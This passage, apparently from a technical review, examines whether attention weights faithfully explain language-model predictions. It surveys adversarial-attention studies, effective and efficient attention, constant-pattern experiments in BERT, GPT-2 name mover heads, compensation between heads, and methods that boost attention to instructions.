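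A head must also be able to produce the alternative weights from queries and keys. Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021), in *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification*, argue that Brunner and colleagues overlooked this condition. With keys of 64 entries, the grid of scores between all queries and all positions can have at most 64 independent rows. Bhardwaj and colleagues used Brunner and colleagues' method to build 1,000 alternatives for each film review in a sample of reviews with 66 to 128 tokens. Every alternative would have needed a grid with more independent rows than a head can produce.

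These alternatives therefore don't prove that a real head could have used different weights, and they don't prove the opposite either, because Bhardwaj and colleagues generated them at random, and a random grid nearly always has as many independent rows as its size allows. The researchers conclude that the weights are more identifiable than previously thought but can still be non-unique. They suggest using shorter keys or longer values to make the weights more identifiable. With values of 512 entries, the weights in one trained network remained identifiable for texts of up to about 380 tokens, and classification accuracy did not drop on the ten datasets they tried.

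The proof shows that some differences between weights cannot affect a head's output, so a heatmap may display differences that don't matter. The actual weights are still not uncertain, because a given model computes only one set for a given text.

Brunner and colleagues therefore proposed *effective attention*, which subtracts the part of the weights that has no effect. On Wikipedia text, BERT's effective and original weights were identical for sequences shorter than 64 tokens and became less similar as sequences got longer. The large average weight on separator tokens in the middle layers disappeared in effective attention, which fits the evidence that these tokens contribute little.

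But effective attention doesn't measure how much each word contributed. Suppose "awful", "dull" and "film" are positions in a head whose value vectors each have a single entry, the gₜ in the table. Both sets of weights then have the same effective attention, 0.4 for "awful", 0.2 for "dull" and 0 for "film". Under the original weights, "dull" supplied 1.6 of the total of 2, yet "awful" has the highest effective attention. Effective weights also don't have to add up to 1, and *Effective Attention Sheds Light On Interpretability* (2021) notes that they can be negative or greater than 1.

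### Computed weights and multiple explanations

Wiegreffe and Pinter's first objection to Jain and Wallace is that attention weights can't be chosen freely, because the network computes them with an attention component that it learned together with its other parts. Jain and Wallace bypassed this component and chose new weights separately for each text, so they never showed that any trained network would produce such weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter think a fair test requires a trained network that does. Jain and Wallace had acknowledged that the attention component might be unlikely to produce their alternative weights.

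Wiegreffe and Pinter also reject the inference that an explanation fails because another one exists. They think attention provides an explanation, which need not be the only one. They find it unsurprising that the search for alternative weights succeeded, since there were 179 weights and a single output. In one of Jain and Wallace's examples, the text says that John travelled to the garden and Sandra travelled to the garden, and the question is where Sandra is. Wiegreffe and Pinter observe that in question-answering examples like this, the alternative weights pick out another word of the right type, which could also lead to the correct answer.

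Jain and Wallace had anticipated this objection too. They accept that a prediction may have several plausible explanations but think a heatmap should then highlight all of them. The disagreement is partly about what a heatmap is meant to show. Finding a second set of words sufficient for the prediction is no problem if the highlighted words are only meant to be enough evidence for it, but refutes the claim that the prediction would have been different without them.

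### Four tests of learned attention

Wiegreffe and Pinter ran four experiments on the two-class tasks. They first trained the same networks with the attention weights fixed to be equal, to check whether attention helped at all. They scored the networks by F1, which combines the share of positive predictions that are correct with the share of positive cases found, and is 1 for a perfect classifier.

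| Task | F1 with learned weights | F1 with equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 |
| Anaemia | 0.938 | 0.899 |
| Film reviews (IMDb) | 0.902 | 0.879 |
| Film-review sentences (SST) | 0.831 | 0.822 |
| News (AG News) | 0.964 | 0.960 |
| Newsgroup posts (20 Newsgroups) | 0.942 | 0.934 |

Learned attention made little difference on the last three tasks. Wiegreffe and Pinter argue that such tasks can't settle the dispute, because changing the attention weights will obviously have little effect on a network that doesn't need them. They dropped the news and newsgroup tasks and kept SST as a borderline case. This is a reasonable way to choose tasks for studying attention, but someone looking at a heatmap seldom knows whether the model needed attention, so the weights shown may have mattered little to the prediction.

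Wiegreffe and Pinter trained the network eight times from different random starting points to see how much attention weights vary when no one is trying to change them. On SST, the weights changed surprisingly little. On hospital notes from patients without diabetes, they varied so much that the large differences Jain and Wallace had found there look less remarkable.

Wiegreffe and Pinter also tested whether the weights identify useful words. They trained a simpler network that processes each word without its context and then takes a weighted average of the results. They tried equal weights, weights learned by the simple network, weights from the original recurrent network, and weights from a recurrent network trained to attend differently.

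| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | SST | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original recurrent network | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Network trained to attend differently | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original network's weights worked better than those the simple network learned itself. On IMDb, the original weights gave an F1 of 0.905, compared with 0.700 for the adversarial weights, which were worse than equal weights. Anaemia was an exception. Wiegreffe and Pinter think this is because its notes contain a few telltale words that were hard to move weight away from, even in adversarial training, so the adversarial weights stayed closer to the original ones than on the other tasks.

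The adversarial network came from the fourth experiment, which was their answer to Jain and Wallace's search. They trained a second recurrent network to reproduce the first one's predictions while attending to different words. For each text, training minimised

TVD between the predictions − λ × KL(new weights, original weights)

where KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between two sets of weights that also forms the two halves of the JSD. A larger λ pushes the weights further apart at the expense of the match between predictions. The second network computes all its weights with its own attention component and has to use the same parameters for every text. For each task, the table shows the network with the best F1 among those whose average JSD exceeded 0.4.

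| Task | F1 of the original network | F1 of the new network | TVD between predictions | JSD between weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.775 | 0.015 | 0.409 |
| Anaemia | 0.938 | 0.942 | 0.017 | 0.481 |
| SST | 0.831 | 0.823 | 0.036 | 0.514 |
| IMDb | 0.902 | 0.906 | 0.014 | 0.405 |

These networks attend quite differently from the original and classify about as well. On IMDb, pushing the attention weights further from the original's raised the JSD to 0.691, almost the maximum, and the F1 was still 0.888. On diabetes, the same degree of difference reduced the F1 to 0.643, which is lower than with equal weights.

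The trained networks nevertheless produced less extreme attention weights than Jain and Wallace's search did for a comparable change in the predictions. For a review that begins "brilliant and moving performances", the search put all the weight on one arbitrary word, while the trained network kept weights above 0.1 on several words. All three versions gave a positive label a probability above 0.998.

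Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded from these results that adversarial weights do exist for some tasks, and wrote that this should make researchers hesitate to treat attention as the one true, faithful account of a prediction. They also accepted that most of their curves, which plot change in prediction against change in attention, support the claim that attention is easy to manipulate, but thought Jain and Wallace had greatly exaggerated the effect. Their main remaining claim was that whether attention explains a prediction depends on whether one wants a plausible or a faithful explanation.

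### How far the evidence reaches

Jain and Wallace's search shows that different attention weights could have given the same prediction, but it provides little information about how the network made that prediction. In a long text, the weights outnumber the dimensions of the vector they produce, so alternatives must exist, and the search selects those that differ most from the original weights. The random shuffles are better evidence because nobody selected them for preserving the output. If most of them barely change the prediction, the prediction depended little on which positions received the large weights.

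The objection that the network computes the attention weights has less force against the shuffles. Testing what depends on part of a network requires changing that part and holding the rest fixed, even if this puts the network in a state it would never reach by itself. Such a state can make a large change in the prediction harder to interpret, since the final layer may respond badly to an unfamiliar average, but it is harder to see how unfamiliarity would produce a small change.

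However, small changes in the prediction don't show that the highlighted word was unimportant. Because a recurrent encoder mixes information from different words before attention, the prediction might depend heavily on the word "waste" even if it hardly depends on the weight at that word's position.

This also makes Wiegreffe and Pinter's experiment with the simple network harder to interpret. If the adversarial network moves information from "waste" to "was", a large weight on "was" may correctly show where its prediction came from. The same weight would be useless in a network that processes "was" without context. The experiment is good evidence that ordinary training leads attention to words that are informative on their own, so the learned weights aren't arbitrary. But it doesn't establish that a heatmap is faithful to the network that produced it.

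The adversarially trained networks answer the objection that attention weights must be computed by the network, and their results support Jain and Wallace more than Wiegreffe and Pinter's title suggests. A network can be accurate and make nearly the same predictions as the original while attending to different words. But it also has different word vectors, so each network's heatmap could be faithful to that network. A model's heatmap therefore doesn't show which words the task requires, or which words another equally good model uses.

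### Positions taken since 2019

Later researchers disagreed about how to frame the question as well as how to answer it, according to the survey by Bibal and colleagues. Ju and colleagues (2021) agreed with Wiegreffe and Pinter about manipulated weights, arguing that a network with such weights no longer counts as a trained model. Liu and colleagues (2020) thought the debate was premature without a good definition of an explanation and a way to evaluate one. Grimsley and colleagues (2020) argued that attention weights alone can't be causal explanations, because researchers can't isolate the link between attention and the output from the rest of the model.

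According to the survey, Vashishth and colleagues (2019) found that the answer depends on the task. They concluded that attention over a single text, as in judging a review, works like a gate, and that its weights don't explain the prediction. But changing the learned weights considerably harmed performance in translation, in tasks that compare two texts, and in networks built on self-attention. All the tasks in Wiegreffe and Pinter's experiments, and most of those in Jain and Wallace's, are single-text tasks, so their results may understate attention's importance elsewhere.

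Several studies tried to explain why altering the weights changes predictions so little. Tutek and Šnajder (2020) suggested that all the words have roughly the same influence on the prediction. Mohankumar and colleagues also found that shuffling the weights changed little in recurrent networks, so they trained networks whose word vectors were more distinct. People found the heatmaps from these networks more plausible, and the weights were more faithful. This explanation fits the arithmetic of the three-word review, since moving weight between words has no effect if their gₜ are equal.

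Bibal and colleagues consider both effective attention and supervised attention promising. Supervised attention trains a network to attend to words that people have marked as important. It often improves accuracy and produces heatmaps that look more sensible, but a network could learn to attend to the marked words while basing its predictions on something else.

### A later defence of attention

In *On explaining with attention matrices*, Naim and Asher (2024) try to restore a one-to-one link between weights and outputs. Like effective attention, their "efficient attention" removes a part of the weights that has no effect on the weighted sum, but only a part whose entries add up to zero, so the remaining weights still add up to 1. They argue that this makes the remaining weights a real probability distribution and therefore easier to interpret.

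In the three-word review, the method changes both the original weights (0.1, 0.8 and 0.1) and the alternative weights (0.5, 0 and 0.5) to one third for each word. This removes the conflict between the two heatmaps, but in this case the result no longer shows which word the network attended to. Naim and Asher likewise report that efficient weights tend to be fairly uniform, which they use to explain why equal and shuffled weights often work well.

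The proof that efficient weights can't be negative is wrong. Suppose three positions have attention weights of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, and value vectors with one entry each, 0, 1 and 10. The efficient weights are then about 0.55, 0.49 and −0.04. They add up to 1 and give the same output as the original weights, but they aren't a probability distribution because one of them is negative.

Naim and Asher's experiments used the same kind of recurrent networks as the 2019 studies, on four of the same datasets. Efficient weights are constructed to give practically the same predictions as the original weights, and in these experiments they did. Naim and Asher also report that the original weights and Wiegreffe and Pinter's adversarial weights had nearly the same efficient weights, and conclude that the apparent alternatives share a common core.

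That can't be true in general of weights that preserve only the prediction. In these networks, word vectors have at least 128 entries, and an SST sentence averages 19 words. The vectors of so few words are normally linearly independent. When they are, the method leaves every weight unchanged, so two different heatmaps remain different. The method guarantees a match only if two sets of weights produce the same averaged vector. Jain and Wallace required only the same final probability, which many averaged vectors can produce.

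In another experiment, Naim and Asher replaced each weight a with 1 − a, and both the efficient weights and the predictions changed. But for a sentence of 19 words, the new numbers add up to 18 instead of 1, so without rescaling, the experiment doesn't compare two possible sets of attention weights. Naim and Asher expect their results to carry over to full transformers but did not test any.

### Whether heatmaps help people

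A heatmap could be useful even if it isn't the only possible explanation. In their survey, Bibal and colleagues describe a study in which people judged whether the three words with the largest weights were relevant to a prediction, and agreed closely with one another. This suggests that people can judge plausibility consistently, but the study didn't test whether heatmaps improve their understanding of the model. The survey also reports that Pruthi and colleagues showed that attention maps can mislead readers about what a model relies on.

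Akula and Zhu (2022), in *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, tested understanding more directly. They randomly divided 180 people with no background in machine learning into nine groups. Everyone saw pictures of birds with the species that an image classifier had predicted. Eight groups also saw explanations, with a different method for each group, and the ninth saw none. Participants then had to predict which images the classifier would get right.

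Five of the methods produced heatmaps of the image. People who saw these predicted the classifier's successes and failures no better than people who saw no explanation. People did significantly better with two other methods. One showed how much a concept, such as stripes, mattered for a prediction, and the other showed what change to the image would have changed the answer. On a scale from 0 to 9, participants rated the usefulness of the heatmaps at 1.5 to 2.1 and that of the three methods without heatmaps at 6.1 to 7.4. The heatmaps also didn't help people recognise which of three classifiers was the most reliable.

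The five heatmaps came from gradients and methods such as LIME. Despite the paper's title, none showed attention weights, because the classifier was a convolutional network, which has no attention heads. Other researchers have used such measures to judge attention, but Akula and Zhu didn't test whether attention weights are faithful. Their results suggest that highlighting parts of an input may not help people predict a model's mistakes. This could also apply to attention heatmaps of text, although reading highlighted words is a different task from looking at highlighted patches of a bird.

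## What happens when a language model's attention is changed

The 2019 researchers changed the attention weights of recurrent networks and reran only a final layer. In a language model, dozens of later layers may process the result, and they can amplify the change, compensate for it or be unaffected by it. Experiments that change attention also differ in what they change, so they don't all test the same claim.

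### Four interventions

The table applies four interventions to the head at "in" in "Paris is in". The average pattern in the third row is made up.

| Intervention | Paris | is | in | What it tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.84 | 0.11 | 0.04 | – |
| Remove the link to "Paris" | 0 | 0.73 | 0.27 | Whether the answer depends on what "in" takes directly from "Paris" |
| Use the head's average pattern | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 | Whether the weights need to depend on this particular text |
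| Remove the head's output | 0.84 | 0.11 | 0.04 | Whether the answer depends on anything the head writes |
| Add 1 to the score of "is" | 0.71 | 0.26 | 0.04 | Whether more weight on "is" changes the answer |

Researchers usually remove a link by setting its attention score to minus infinity. The softmax then divides the missing weight among the other positions, so one vector drops out of the head's output and the others count for more. If the link led to an attention sink, the added weight on the other vectors can have a larger effect than the loss of the sink's vector.

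*Replacing the whole pattern* changes only how the head combines the values. *Removing the output* discards everything the head writes, and researchers put either zeros or the head's average output in its place. Later layers may rely on a vector that the head adds to every text, so using zeros could disrupt them even if that vector contained no information about this text.

*Biasing* a chosen attention score by B multiplies the ratio between its weight and each of the others by exp(B). If this changes the model's answer, then extra weight is enough to affect the model, but this doesn't show that the original answer depended on the original weight.

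### Removing links

*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023) blocked attention links between positions to find out how a model retrieves facts. Only attention moves information between positions, so a prediction that needs information from an earlier word depends on at least one of these links. In the prompt "The capital of France is", "France" is the subject and "capital of" states the relation. Blocking links at different layers showed that information from the relation reached the last position first, and information from the subject arrived in later layers. This order tended to hold even when the subject came before the relation.

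Blocking a link in one layer is a weak test, because the last position may get the same information in the next layer. *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task* (2024) therefore blocked links in the final two layers together. Information can still arrive indirectly, though. If "is" has already copied information from "Paris", "in" can get it from "is" even when every later link from "in" to "Paris" is blocked.

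Removing any link disturbs the model, so a large effect also needs a comparison. *Deneb-Vritra* (2026) blocks links in windows of four layers and compares the effects of blocking different kinds of links in the same layers. For example, it blocks links from an option's marker to that option's name, to its description, or to the other options. *Cultural Binding Heads in Language Models* (2026) removes links in selected heads, first between an item and the identity associated with it, then between the item and an identity not associated with it. If the heads connect the matching pair, only the first removal should weaken the model's preference. The paper also uses 100 repetitions to show how large a change to expect by chance.

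### Constant patterns in BERT and its successors

A head could matter a great deal without needing to adjust its attention weights to each text. Hassid, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *How Much Does Attention Actually Attend?*, tested whether heads need this adjustment in BERT and two later models of the same type, RoBERTa and DeBERTa. They averaged each head's attention weights over many texts and used that fixed pattern for every input. They then kept the altered model frozen, trained a small classifier on its vectors, and compared the classifier's performance with that of one trained on the original model's vectors.

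Replacing every head's pattern lowered performance by 8% on average over six tasks. Replacing half of them made almost no difference, and some models even improved slightly. Hassid and colleagues conclude that these models depend less on input-specific attention than people had thought. Their results for the smaller RoBERTa suggest that the answer varies a lot between tasks. (The scores use different measures, but 1 is perfect on all of them.)

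| Task | Original patterns | Average patterns | All weights zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the sentence grammatical? | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.09 |
| Do two sentences mean the same? | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| Is the film review positive? | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| Find the names | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.57 |
| Label the parts of speech | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.87 |

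The last column shows how well the classifier does without any attention. Attention adds 0.35 to the score for finding names, and the average patterns still add 0.32. For judging whether one sentence follows from another, attention adds 0.12 and the average patterns add only 0.03. An average drop of 8% hides this difference, partly because some of these tasks need little attention.

The average patterns still mix information between words, so the experiment tests whether the model needs attention weights that change with the text, not whether it needs attention at all. About 90% of the patterns put much of their weight on the current word or its neighbours, and about 40% put most of it on BERT's special tokens.

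The new classifier further complicates the interpretation because it could adapt to the altered vectors. Good performance shows that the vectors still contain usable information, but not that a finished model would have given the same answers. The researchers also tested the models on their original training task, guessing hidden words, and the damage was greater. The average log-probability of the right word fell by 1 to 1.5, so its probability fell by a factor of about 2.7 to 4.5 if the logarithms are natural.

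Hassid and colleagues think the models performed badly after any change because they had specialised in this task. They point to ELECTRA, a similar model with a different training task, whose log-probability fell by only 0.44. But ELECTRA was already much worse at guessing hidden words, so its log-probability had less room to fall. Across the six other tasks, the performance of the models that were originally best also dropped the most. The study included no left-to-right model, so it provides little direct evidence about current chatbots.

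### Heads that copy a name

Removing particular heads can show what they do. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this with the smallest GPT-2. They gave it unfinished sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary". On average, the final score for the right name was 3.56 higher than for the wrong one, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 in favor of the right name.

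To find the heads responsible, the researchers ran the model on similar sentences with three unrelated names. They then replaced one head's output in the original run with its output from the new run, and let the change affect the final scores only along paths that avoided other heads. Changing any of three heads this way greatly reduced the correct name's lead. These *name mover heads* gave "Mary" an average attention weight of 0.59 from the last position.

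Wang and colleagues also found that the more weight a name mover put on a name, the more strongly it wrote in the direction that makes that name likely, with a correlation above 0.81. If one of these heads attended only to a single name, that name was among its five most promoted tokens over 95% of the time, compared with under 20% for an average head. For these heads and sentences, a large weight on "Mary" is therefore good evidence of both a contribution and a direct effect on the prediction.

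The same experiment found two heads that also attend to names but make the model less likely to predict them. Their heatmaps would suggest the same interpretation as the name movers' heatmaps.

The name movers put more weight on "Mary" than on "John" because of four other heads. These four heads attend to the second "John" and change the name movers' queries so that the name movers put less weight on "John". Replacing the four heads' outputs moved some of the name movers' weight back to the first "John". These outputs mainly carry the position of "John" and, to a lesser extent, the name itself.

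Large attention weights don't generally identify the most important heads. Kadem and Zheng describe two 2019 studies that removed heads from transformers. Michel and colleagues found that the heads with the largest average weights were not necessarily the most important. Voita and colleagues found that heads that attended strongly to neighbouring words were among the least important, while some with lower weights were essential for handling rare words.

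### How other heads compensate

When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers at once, the lead of the right name fell by only 5% because other heads took over. They picked out the eight heads with the largest direct effect after the removal and called them *backup name movers*. In the unaltered model, four of these already behaved much like name movers. Of the other four, two copied both names equally and two mostly copied "John" or the subject of a clause.

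Removing a head can understate its contribution if another head compensates. Suppose head A adds 2 to the score of "France" and head B adds 0.1, for a total of 2.1. If B adds 1.9 when A is removed, the total falls by only 0.2, even though A supplied 2 of the original 2.1.

Redundancy can produce the same result without any head changing its behaviour, just as leave-one-out can miss redundant words. Kadem and Zheng point out that if two heads do the same job, removing them one at a time makes both look unimportant.

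In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that when they removed one attention layer, another compensated, even in language models trained without dropout. Dropout randomly switches off parts of a network during training, which trains the network to work with parts missing, and Wang and colleagues had suspected that it caused the compensation. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues also found that late feed-forward layers lower the score of the most likely token. If these layers lower the score less when the token becomes less likely, that would offset part of the damage from removing an attention layer.

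Some of this offsetting happens even when the model is unaltered. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng et al., 2026) compared what successive layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, each layer tended to undo part of what the previous one had added, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2 between the two additions. If both are equally long, the later one cancels about a fifth of the earlier one. The correction grows roughly in proportion to what it corrects, so removing a layer's output also removes part of the correction. GPT-2 did not show this pattern, so the pattern can't explain GPT-2's backup name movers.

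Holding other parts of the model fixed, as Kamath and colleagues did in the "Aunt Sally" experiment, reveals some of what compensation hides.

### More weight on function words

Biasing attention upwards avoids removing anything. Dangal and Shakya (2026) used this method to test whether function words act as relays, in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*. In their account, articles, prepositions and punctuation marks collect information from nearby words and keep it available to later ones. They studied GPT-2, OPT-1.3B, and the 1- and 3-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.2.

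The average attention weight across all heads and layers fell steeply as the distance between the query and the attended token grew to about 40 or 50 tokens, then levelled off. At 50 tokens it was 90% lower than at 5 tokens in GPT-2 and 79% lower in OPT. Some decline is unavoidable because the weights must add up to 1 over a growing number of tokens.

At a distance of exactly 100 tokens, the average jumped to 3.7 times its 5-token level in the smaller Llama and 2.6 times in OPT. This peak was false because, for a query at position 100 (counting from 0), the token 100 places back is the first token, which is an attention sink. A few such queries are enough to distort an average of very small numbers. If the first token gets a weight of 0.6, such queries would account for the whole jump in Llama if they made up about 6 or 7% of the sample. Dangal and Shakya excluded this distance from their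 analysis.

Changing the text gave some support to the relay idea, but only in certain models. Replacing prepositions with line breaks made a later word less likely. In OPT, at 16 of 21 distances, this had a larger effect than replacing the same number of content words. The same was true at only 7 of 20 distances in GPT-2 and at none in the smaller Llama. Results could differ by a factor of two between repeat runs.

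Adding commas between neighbouring content words harmed predictions less than adding random content words did. At 80 tokens in GPT-2, the probability of the target word fell by 0.007 with commas and 0.029 with content words. The researchers inserted the content words at random places, so placement may explain some of the difference.

In their main experiment, Dangal and Shakya left the text unchanged and added a bias of up to 2 points to the attention scores of all function words, in every head and layer. They report that the largest bias raised attention to function words by 16 to 24%.

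| Model | Random seeds | Effect of the bias |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 10 | No significant improvement |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 2 | No significant improvement |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 2 | Worse, by up to 5.0 percentage points |
| OPT-1.3B | 5 | Up to 2.8 points better at short distances, up to 1.5 worse at longer ones |

The gains and losses in OPT roughly cancelled out. Dangal and Shakya conclude that average attention describes what a model does but doesn't control how well it does it, and that function words matter through the information in their vectors. They say adding commas helps because a new comma creates a new vector, while the bias only draws more attention to vectors that are already fixed. That is not quite right, because a bias in one layer changes the vectors that all later layers work on.

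The experiment shows that a crude increase in attention to function words gives no consistent benefit in these models. It is weaker evidence about attention in general, because all the models are small and the harmful result comes from two seeds. The bias was also the same in every head, so useful changes in some heads could have cancelled harmful ones in others.

The size of the shift is uncertain too. The researchers measured it only at a distance of 5 tokens, so sinks may have absorbed much of the added weight at longer distances. A bias of 2 should also have a larger effect than the measured 16 to 24% in most heads; in the running example, it would raise the weight on "is" from 0.11 to 0.49. The starting values in this check almost match the earlier averages over all words at that distance, so the figures may include content words, whose weights the bias lowers. In that case, function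 words gained more than reported.

A final test checked whether models whose attention falls off faster are worse at retrieving facts. Each text contained four facts about people with made-up names, and the model had to rank the right name above the other three. With the fact 80 tokens back, OPT succeeded 84% of the time and the smaller Llama 58.5%. Attention fell off faster in Llama, so this result points toward a link, although Dangal and Shakya treat it as strong evidence against one. GPT-2, whose attention fell off at a rate close to Llama's, did worse than chance, so other differences between the models also matter.

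A language model stores the keys and values of earlier tokens so that it doesn't have to recompute them. To save memory, methods such as H2O and SnapKV discard those of tokens that have received little attention. Dangal and Shakya warn that this could delete tokens the model still needs, but they did not test it. A token can receive little attention until a later question makes it important. However, a rule based on attention weight does keep the sinks, which some models need even though their values are close to zero. A fair test would use different rules to discard the same number of tokens and compare the answers.

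### More weight on instructions

Raising attention to instructions has worked better, including in much larger models. Venkateswaran and Contractor (2025), in *Spotlight Your Instructions*, tested seven models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. Their method, SpotLight, measures the share p of each query's attention weight that falls on the instructions. If p is below a target t, SpotLight adds ln(t / p) to the instructions' attention scores. With a share of 0.02 and a target of 0.1, this adds 1.6 to the scores and raises the share to 0.093.

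The test used 541 prompts with instructions that a program can check, such as a minimum word count. The percentage of prompts on which the model followed every instruction rose for all seven models.

| Model | Unmodified | With SpotLight |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 42% | 53% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 42% | 51% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 45% | 54% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 49% | 55% |

SpotLight also improved answers to questions that required combining two passages, by 5 points in the 70-billion-parameter Llama and 2 in the largest Qwen. But the researchers highlighted the supporting facts, which gave the modified model a hint that the original did not have. The method did not improve responses to requests to be helpful or supportive, and an extreme target made the output incoherent.

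Guardieiro, Khare and colleagues (2025), in *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models*, used a simpler method that adds the same constant, B, to the attention score of every instruction token in all heads. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, it matched or beat the alternatives, including SpotLight and ordinary prompting, on 15 tasks. Their theory treats the instruction and the rest of the prompt as sets of rules that compete for attention. Adding B makes each applicable instruction rule count exp(B) times as much relative to each competing rule. If B is too large, it also suppresses details the model needs to answer.

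These results don't contradict the null results for function words. An instruction directly restricts the answer, whereas the word "of" may contain little that is useful for the next prediction. The successful experiments also used models trained to follow instructions and measured whether they followed them. These experiments show that extra attention can help, but not that too little attention caused the original mistakes, because a bias might correct an error that had another cause.

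### Unfamiliar states

A large effect can be as hard to interpret as a null result. Suppose the head in the running example has the transformed values used earlier, which point in the same direction and have lengths of 0.1, 2 and 1. Adding 5 to the score of "is" makes the head's output more than five times as long. If the answer changes, it may be because "is" contains relevant information, or because later layers have never received such a long vector from this head.

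*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that common interventions often produce internal vectors outside the range that occurs naturally. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) explains that this is harmless if later computations ignore the unusual part of the vector, but "pernicious" if it activates a hidden pathway that produces the expected behaviour in a way the model never otherwise uses. An intervention can therefore produce the predicted result and still support the wrong account of how the model works.

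Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, set out two conditions that help separate these problems. *Agreement* means that an explanation predicts the effect of an intervention before anyone carries it out:

|observed change − predicted change| ≤ tolerance

*Validity* means that training prepared the model for the altered state. Otherwise, the result may reflect how the model extrapolates to something unfamiliar.

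An attention weight doesn't meet the first condition on its own, because a weight of 0.84 on "Paris" doesn't predict how far the score of "France" will fall. Predicting the fall requires a rule that converts weights into effects, such as the coefficients that AT2 learns for each head. If the rule predicts a fall of 2 points and the observed fall is 0.2, the two don't agree within a tolerance of 0.5. The rule may be wrong about what the head does, or it may be right about the head's direct effect but not account for compensation.

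The interventions differ in how well they meet the validity condition. A small bias may keep the weights within their usual range, but a large one often won't. Wang and colleagues replaced heads' outputs with averages because replacing them with zeros gave noisy results, but an average may also be a vector that no real text produces. Inserting a head's output from another text avoids this problem, although the combination of that output with the rest of the original run may still be one that no real text produces.

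Madsen and colleagues try to meet the condition through training. Their model, Steerling-8B, learns to fill in masked tokens, so masking a word to measure its importance gives the model the kind of input it was trained on. This supports tests that mask words, but not tests that delete heads or block attention links, which the training did not cover.

Training a model with some words or heads removed can also make it more likely to compensate for their absence. If it has learned to do so, it may give nearly the same answer when one of them is removed. The intervention is valid, and its small effect shows that the model can manage without that word or head, but not that the word or head played no role when it was present.

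Researchers can test some predictions about heads with ordinary text, without deleting parts of the model or creating artificial internal states. Wang and colleagues had found that GPT-2 uses repetition to identify the wrong name, so they predicted that repeating the right name would make it choose the wrong one more often. They inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before "John gave a bottle of milk to". The model then preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence mentioned "John" instead, the rate was 0.4%, so the added length doesn't explain the increase. The result supports their account of how the heads work together, although it doesn't isolate the effect of any one head.
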